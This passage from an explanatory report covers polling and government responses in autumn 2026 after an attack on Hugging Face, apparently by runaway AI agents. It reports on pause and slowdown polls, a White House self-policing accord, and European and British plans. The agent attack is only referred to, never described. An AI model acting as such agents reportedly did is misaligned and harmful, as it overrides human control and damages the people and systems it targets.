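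The warnings may have reached more people than the attack on Hugging Face did. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the attack. Amodei gave the attack as one of his reasons for writing his essay, so it may have indirectly influenced some people who didn't know about it.

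Other causes were unrelated to runaway agents. Residents objected to noisy data centres, young people worried about jobs, and candidates were campaigning for the midterm elections on 3 November. Pessimism was also rising before the attack. Gallup's eight-point increase came between 2025 and May 2026, and if that trend had continued, a September poll would have found more pessimism even without an incident.

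LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four British adults surveyed by Opinium said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. About a third of those aged 18 to 34 said the same. The great majority of these people had cut down rather than stopped.

Opinium's Priya Minhas took this as a sign that the debate was affecting behaviour as well as attitudes. It may have been, but the survey relies on people's explanations of their own behaviour, which is also the weakness of asking students whether films shaped their views. Someone who got bored with a chatbot in August might cite the warnings because they seem a more serious reason. Records of the same people's chatbot use before and after the warnings would be more convincing.

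Pollsters could isolate the effect of the incidents with an experiment. They would tell a random half of their sample about the attack on Hugging Face and the other half about an ordinary attack by human criminals, then ask everyone how worried they were about losing control of AI. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the agents added to the usual fear of hacking. Engagious came closest to this with its focus groups, but it had no comparison group.

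### Slow it down, or stop?

Americans largely agreed that someone should supervise AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who thought it very important. When the pollsters asked about requiring developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favour and 9% against. Support for a policy often shrinks when people hear about its drawbacks, so 86% is impressive for a question that mentioned one. However, the question didn't mention other possible drawbacks, such as higher prices or China taking the lead in AI.

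Opinion on the pace of development depends much more on the choices that pollsters offer.

| Poll, September 2026 | What people could choose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US | Four options for what companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times, US | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
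| Politico, in The Blaze, US | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Opinium, in LBC, UK | Options that included a pause and a permanent stop | 37% pause until safeguards are stronger, 18% stop altogether |

Nearly half of Americans chose a pause in Politico's poll, but many of them would probably have accepted something milder. When Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, only 30% chose to stop, and that stop would last only until somebody had evaluated the systems. CBS News found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the country needed AI to compete and needed to develop it faster than China.

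Wanting AI to slow down seems to conflict with wanting to beat China, unless a person hopes that both countries will slow down together. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was.

Support for a pause was similar elsewhere. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people each in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. The Ukrainian news site Irtafax reported in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) that between 45% and 51% in each country wanted a pause, while between 31% and 40% wanted work on more powerful models to continue. An average of 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity; the American figure was higher, at 17%.

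### What governments did

The American government mostly chose voluntary measures. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax". ABC News reports that on 29 September he met technology leaders at the White House and announced that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

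Eighty-six percent of Americans said they supported requiring companies to meet independent standards. An outside auditor is close to that, but a company can leave a voluntary agreement when it becomes inconvenient. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, most respondents thought federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards.

People at both ends of American politics demanded federal action, including the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump. Congress did little that autumn, partly because the House of Representatives was in recess until November. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", and in October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it.

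Trump's voters were less united behind fast AI development than his policy might suggest. Among his 2024 voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. Yet Irtafax reports that almost half thought the United States shouldn't give up its lead, even if keeping it meant taking risks.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, supported a more cautious approach to the most powerful models. She told the European Parliament that she would hold talks with leading AI companies and work with other countries on model testing and early warnings of danger. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that cooperation on AI would be central to his country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Both leaders promised talks, but 69% of British adults in Opinium's survey wanted more regulation and 6% wanted less.

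Labow reports that 31% of American voters approved of Trump's handling of AI. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, including similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey, 49% of respondents trusted neither party on AI. That was a higher share than for any of the 12 other issues the pollsters asked about, including inflation, crime and healthcare. The next highest was corruption in government, at 41%.
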